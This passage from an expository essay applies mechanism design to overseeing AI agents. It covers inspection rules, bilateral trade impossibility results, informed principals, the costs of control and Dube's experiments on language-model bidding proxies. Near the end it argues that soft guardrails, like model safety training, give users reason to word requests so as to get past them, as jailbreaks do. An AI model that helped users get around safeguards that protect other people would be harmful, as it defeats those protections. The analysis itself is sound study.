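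Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, but choosing the better of two simple plans comes reasonably close. In the first, the principal inspects the agent's proposal and accepts it if its value minus the inspection cost exceeds a set threshold. In the second, she takes the option with the highest expected value without inspecting it. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that the better plan yields at least a third of the best policy's value if consulting the agent is free. If all inspections cost the same, it yields at least half. These guarantees hold whatever the agent's preferences are, so the principal does not need to learn them.

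The principal must again be able to commit, because an agent that expects an inspection proposes only good options, which tempts her to skip the inspection and save the 0.02. She might instead inspect at random. If the agent's favorite good option were worth half as much to it as its favorite bad one, inspecting half of all proposals would be enough to deter it from proposing the bad one. Deterring an agent with a stronger preference for the bad option would take more frequent inspections, and the principal may not know how strong that preference is. Hajiaghayi and colleagues consider only fixed inspection rules and leave random ones as an open problem.

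With several agents, she can also inspect less by choosing a default. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (2024) describes a result by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman about a principal who has one item to give away and can pay to verify what it is worth to each claimant. Under her best rule, she picks a favored agent in advance. If no other agent claims a value above a threshold, the favored agent receives the item and she checks nobody.

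## A buyer and a seller: drawing the truth from both sides

Most rules for screening an AI require honesty only from the agent. But a principal may also gain by misstating what she knows, such as how much a project is worth to her. The standard test of whether rules can get both sides to be honest is bilateral trade, in which one seller and one buyer bargain over a single item. Each privately knows what the item is worth to them, and either may refuse to trade.

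Suppose a seller owns a violin that is worth s to her and b to a buyer, in thousands of dollars. Each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the two are independent. Trade is efficient if the violin changes hands exactly when b is greater than s. Each such trade creates a gain of b − s. The average gain over all pairs, counting zero for those who should not trade, is 1/6.

### Why some good trades must fail

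Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under ordinary conditions no bargaining procedure can ensure that the item is traded exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere within an interval, and the intervals overlap. Both parties are risk-neutral, and each one's payoff is their money plus the item's value to them if they hold it. Each may refuse to take part after learning their own value, and no outsider contributes money. The theorem covers any procedure, including haggling and sealed bids, because the revelation principle makes it enough to consider rules under which both parties report their values honestly.

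The proof calculates how much the buyer and seller must gain on average for both to be honest about their values. A buyer with value b could always claim a slightly lower value, b − ε. He would then get the violin as often as a buyer who really had that value, and gain ε more each time. To keep him honest, the rules must let a buyer's expected payoff rise with his value at a rate equal to his chance of getting the violin. Under efficient trade, a buyer with value b gets it with probability b, so his expected payoff must be at least b²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, sellers must also average at least 1/6. Honesty therefore requires an average total gain of at least 1/3, but efficient trade creates only 1/6.

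In general, the shortfall is

∫ F(t) · [1 − G(t)] dt,

where F(t) is the probability that the seller's value is below t, G(t) is the probability that the buyer's is, and t runs over the overlap of the two intervals. Both factors are positive inside the overlap, so there is always a shortfall.

A broker could make both parties honest by charging the buyer the seller's reported value and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither could improve their price by lying. But the broker would lose b − s on every trade, or 1/6 on average.

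Without a broker willing to lose money, the parties have to give up the trades that create the least. In this example, honesty costs an average of 1 minus the gap between the two values for each completed trade. Trade can cover that cost only if the average gap among completed trades is at least 1/2. Under efficient trade, it is 1/3. If the parties trade only when the gap is at least g, the average gap is (1 + 2g)/3, which reaches 1/2 at g = 1/4. The best feasible rule is therefore to trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, and the average gain is

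∫ d(1 − d) dd, from 1/4 to 1, = 9/64 ≈ 0.141.

A simple game achieves this. Both parties name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Chatterjee and Samuelson had found an equilibrium in which a seller with value s asks for ⅔s + ¼ and a buyer with value b offers ⅔b + 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.30 asks for 0.45, and a buyer with a value of 0.50 offers about 0.42, so they don't trade, although a trade would have created a gain of 0.20.

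| Arrangement | When they trade | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade, with a subsidy of 1/6 | b is above s | 0.167 |
| Best rule without a subsidy | b exceeds s by at least 1/4 | 0.141 |
| Price fixed at 1/2, either may refuse | s is below 1/2 and b is above it | 0.125 |
| Broker who maximizes profit | b exceeds s by at least 1/2 | 0.083 |

The best rule captures 84 percent of the possible gain here, but it can do worse with other distributions. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that the best rule captures at least half whenever the two values are independent and the possible gain is finite. They also constructed cases where it captures barely more than half.

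Efficient trade is possible under some conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. The only worthwhile trade is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces that trade and no other. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that people simply add the item's value to their money. Efficient trade is then possible if people want the item more as they get richer and their preferences do not depend too strongly on private information. A later version of the paper lists several proofs that trade also approaches efficiency as the numbers of competing buyers and sellers grow.

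### Agreeing before anyone knows

The parties also don't need an outside subsidy if they commit early enough. In *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979) found efficient, self-financing rules that induce honest reports when the parties' types are independent. Each party's payment reflects the average effect of its report on the others.

For the violin, one version of these rules has the buyer pay the seller

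¼ + (b² − s²)/2,

whether or not the violin changes hands. A buyer who reports b takes the violin from every seller with a lower value, which costs sellers b²/2 on average. A seller who reports s keeps it from every buyer with a lower value, which costs buyers s²/2 on average. Since each party bears the cost that their report imposes on the other, each does best to tell the truth.

Before they know their values, the buyer and seller each expect to gain 1/12, which together makes the full 1/6. Once the buyer knows his value b, he expects to gain b²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if b is below about 0.41. For example, if his value is 0.2 and the seller's is 0.6, he pays $90 and gets nothing. A buyer with a value that low would like to withdraw, and so would a seller whose value is above 0.59. If they are allowed to, the theorem applies again.

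### From trade to approval

Approval resembles bilateral trade when only the agent knows its cost of doing the work and only the principal knows the benefit. If they can only accept or refuse fixed terms, they are like the traders with a fixed price. Each side answers honestly, but some worthwhile projects don't go ahead because the terms suit only one side.

An employee and an employer can usually both refuse, and neither can count on a third party to pay them for being honest. Even so, they can agree on a review policy when the employee is hired, before either knows what the projects will be. An AI agent often cannot refuse to take part. The developer may also give up nothing by rewarding it during training, as Bergemann and colleagues assume, so the rewards would amount to an unlimited subsidy. The theorem is therefore a weaker obstacle for a developer training an AI than for two firms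 negotiating a contract.

If every project costs the agent at most 0.5 and is worth at least 0.6 to the principal, the costs and values don't overlap, and a fixed payment of 0.55 gets every project done.

The theorem does not apply when both sides have the same payoffs. If the violin's buyer and seller were two departments of one orchestra and cared only about the orchestra's total benefit, neither would gain by exaggerating. They could tell each other their values and get the full 1/6 without any payment. The human and the agent in the file-deletion game fell short of the ideal only because they could not tell each other enough.

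### When the author of the rules has a secret

So far, nobody with private information has chosen the rules. If the violin's seller can name a take-it-or-leave-it price, she does best to ask for (1 + s)/2. If she asks for 0.6, the buyer can infer that the violin is worth 0.2 to her. This doesn't hurt her, because his decision depends only on whether the violin is worth more than 0.6 to him. She earns 1/12 on average, or about 0.08, compared with 9/128, or about 0.07, when they split the difference. But their total gain falls from 9/64 to 1/8.

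Economists call this a case of private values, meaning that the principal's secret affects only her own payoff. With common values, her secret also affects the agent's payoff, so he has reason to look for clues in her offer. For example, an executive who offers an unusually large bonus for finishing a project may reveal that she expects it to be difficult. The informed-principal problem is how the principal should choose the rules, given what her choice may reveal.

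*Informed Principal Problems in Bilateral Trading* (Nishimura, 2021) uses Myerson's (1983) inscrutability principle. Suppose that different types of principal would propose different contracts. They could instead all propose the same contract, under which the principal reports her type after the agent accepts, and the terms for that type then apply. An agent who would have accepted each contract separately will accept the combined one. Analysts can therefore assume that every type makes the same offer and that the agent learns nothing from it. However, the agent may still draw conclusions about the principal's type if she proposes something else.

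Concealment can even benefit her. If the agent doesn't know her type, his reasons to take part and to be honest need to hold only on average over her possible types. One type can then demand more than he would knowingly accept from her, while another gives him more reason to be honest than he needs. In their 1990 paper on private values, Maskin and Tirole describe the types as traders who exchange this slack. They find that the principal almost always does strictly better than if the agent knew her information. Nishimura notes that the advantage disappears when each party's payoff is just money plus the value of the item to them, which is why the violin's seller does no better than if her value were public.

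Maskin and Tirole (1992) turned to common values in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal, II*. Suppose a founder wants to sell her firm. A sound firm is worth 8 to the buyer and 4 to her, while a weak one is worth 4 to him and 0 to her. Three in four firms are sound. Only the founder knows which kind she has, and she makes the offer.

| Arrangement | Gain to founder of sound firm | Gain to founder of weak firm |
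|---|---|---|
| Buyer knows the firm's quality | 4 | 4 |
| Every founder sells the whole firm for 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Sound firm: half sold for 4; weak firm: all sold for 4 | 2 | 4 |

The price of 7 is the firm's average value to the buyer, so he accepts it if every founder asks for it. In the last row, founders of sound firms prove their quality by keeping half. A founder of a weak firm gains nothing by copying them, since she gets 4 either way. These are the best terms founders can get if the buyer must be willing to accept them whatever he believes about the firm.

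If the founder's only secret were the firm's worth to her, and every firm were worth 8 to the buyer, she would ask for 8 and he would accept. With common values, the second and third rows are both equilibria, as are many others between them. All the founders prefer the second row, but it fails the intuitive criterion, the test that ruled out "never ask, always trust" in the warehouse. A founder could offer to keep a fifth of the firm and sell the rest at a price that values the whole firm at 7.9. If the buyer believed the firm was sound, this offer would bring the founder of a sound firm 3.12 instead of 3, but the founder of a weak one only 6.32 instead of 7. Only the founder of a sound firm would gain from making the offer, so the buyer should believe her, and the common price cannot last.

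Maskin and Tirole proved that when only the principal has private information, the outcome in the third row is the only one that passes this test. Nishimura extends the result to trades in which both sides have private information, provided that each side's information adds separately to the item's value. The prediction that the principal ends up in her worst equilibrium depends on the test. Other theories, including one of Myerson's, assume that a principal who can explain herself won't choose an outcome that is worse for all her types.

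Refusing a set of rules can reveal information too. In *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment*, Balzer and Schneider (2022) give the example of two parties who could settle a dispute through arbitration, but either can insist on a trial. Insisting may suggest a strong case, and the other side will adjust its strategy. They propose that each party deposit information beforehand, perhaps with a lawyer, who releases a blurred version only if someone refuses arbitration. The release can be designed to make refusal as unattractive as possible. In equilibrium, everyone takes part and nothing is released. The remedy also works when a principal with private information proposes the rules, but only if the parties cannot commit to ignoring the released information.

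### What control tells a worker

A principal's decision to monitor can reveal what she thinks of the agent. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested whether this matters. An agent had 120 points and could give some to a principal, who received two points for every one he gave. Before he chose, she could require him to give a minimum amount. A purely selfish agent would give nothing without a requirement and exactly the minimum with one, so a principal facing such an agent would always earn more by requiring the minimum.

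| Minimum the principal could require | Average given when she required it | Average given when she did not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 |

Most agents gave less when the principal controlled them. A minimum of 5 was far worse for her than no minimum, because it offended generous agents and gained her little from selfish ones. With a minimum of 20, the two effects nearly canceled. When asked, most agents who reacted badly said they saw control as a sign of distrust.

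The size of the effect is uncertain. *Hidden Costs of Control*, a later paper with nearly the same title, repeated the low and medium treatments three times with 364 subjects, and its results largely conflict with the original findings. The hidden costs were mostly small, and trust between principals and agents was low. The subjects' answers about hypothetical jobs were closer to the original findings than their behavior was, which suggests that people may overstate how much control would demotivate them.

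If distrust causes the harm, a principal may be able to avoid some of it by applying the same rule to everyone. An accountant learns little about his manager's opinion of him from a rule that every payment above $10,000 needs two signatures, but he learns more if the rule appears the week after he makes a mistake. This applies the inscrutability principle to monitoring, although these experiments did not test it.

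### Honesty toward one's own agent

A principal may also have to describe what she wants to an agent that acts for her. For example, an advertiser tells an automated bidder how much a customer is worth, and the bidder then competes in auctions. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, asks when the principal does best by telling the agent the truth.

Dube calls the agent a proxy and treats it as a fixed rule that turns each report into an action. The actions it can reach are those that some report would produce. The answer is then short:

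most she can gain by misreporting = payoff from the best reachable action − payoff from the action that an honest report produces.

The right-hand side is the proxy's within-range regret. The two sides are equal because a principal who misreports is choosing among the reachable actions. Honesty is therefore best exactly when the proxy responds to an honest report with the best action it can reach, a property that Dube calls loyalty. Benavoli and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the off-switch game. A loyal proxy can still be unhelpful, since one that always takes the same action gives the principal no reason to lie but ignores her report.

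Suppose a proxy bids whatever value the advertiser reports. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding her true value is best for her, so she should report it honestly. If the winner pays their own bid, she should understate her value, because with an honest report she would pay the full value whenever she won and never make a profit. The proxy's rule therefore suits only the second-price auction.

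### Guardrails and the incentive to misreport

A restriction on the proxy can create the same incentive. In Dube's main example, the winner pays their own bid, and a single rival is equally likely to bid anything from 0 to 300. An advertiser who values the item at 200 does best to bid 100, so a good proxy bids half of the reported value. Suppose a guardrail cuts the part of any bid above 40 by 60 percent. Her bid of 100 becomes 64. She can get it back to 100 by reporting a value of 380, because the proxy then bids 190 and the guardrail reduces that to 100.

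| Guardrail | Bid after an honest report | Payoff from honesty | Best payoff from any report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Shrinks the part above 40 | 64 | 29.0 | 33.3 |
| Blocks every bid above 40 | 40 | 21.3 | 21.3 |

Dube proves that when the principal has a single best reachable action, no guardrail can be binding, truthful, and capability-preserving at once. A guardrail is binding if an honest report no longer produces that action, truthful if honesty is still the principal's best policy, and capability-preserving if some report still produces the action. If a guardrail is both binding and capability-preserving, some dishonest report produces the action, so the principal gains by using it and the guardrail is not truthful. In the table, the soft cap is not truthful, and the hard cap is not capability-preserving.

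The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions, but Dube adds a quantitative version. If the guardrail moves the honest action far enough from the best one to lower the principal's payoff by at least δ, then the fall in her best achievable payoff plus her remaining gain from misreporting is at least δ. She could gain 4.3 by misreporting under the soft cap, while under the hard cap she loses 12 and cannot recover any of it by misreporting.

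Dube tested 25 language models from five providers as bidders under the soft cap. The models were told to maximize the client's expected surplus and did not know about the cap. With every model, a client could gain by exaggerating. The average gain ranged from 2.2 to 5.8 points, compared with an average payoff of 37.5 from perfect bidding, and the client's best report was 1.2 to 1.8 times the true value. Seventeen of the models bid identically, so the results amount to fewer than 25 independent confirmations.

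The effect of the restriction depends on where it acts. When Dube let five models choose from a list of permitted bids instead of changing their bids afterward, four chose the best one, and their clients again did best by reporting their value honestly. The fifth, GPT-4o, bid too high, so its clients would have gained by understating their value. Telling the models the formula for the cap worked less well. Two adjusted correctly or nearly so, but three overcorrected so badly that a client would have had even more to gain from a false report.

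Dube compares such guardrails to the safety training of language models. If a safety layer changes an AI's answer but the user can still get the original with a cleverly worded request, she has a reason to disguise what she wants. This may explain some of the appeal of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. However, Dube imposed the cap from outside and did not measure any model's own refusals, and a user with a reason to look for a misleading prompt may not easily find one.

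"Capability" also covers only what the principal wants. When a guardrail protects other people, its purpose may be to block the outcome she prefers. In that case, a hard limit protects those people and gives her no reason to lie, while a soft limit rewards anyone willing to lie to get past it.

Preserving each principal's best action also doesn't always preserve good results for a group. In another of Dube's examples, two principals each get 4 if both proxies cooperate, while a proxy that plays safe gets 3 for its principal whatever the other does. If each principal expects the other's proxy to cooperate less than three quarters of the time, playing safe is her best action. A guardrail that forbids cooperation still allows each principal's best action, but it rules out the equilibrium in which both get 4.

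The principal therefore needs to know whether her proxy is loyal. Calculating within-range regret exactly is intractable in general, so Dube proposes estimating it from samples and testing again once updates have changed the proxy's behavior by more than a set amount. Nobody can yet certify whether a proxy supplied by a platform serves the user or the platform. Until someone can, Dube advises a principal to reveal only what the proxy needs to reach her best outcome.
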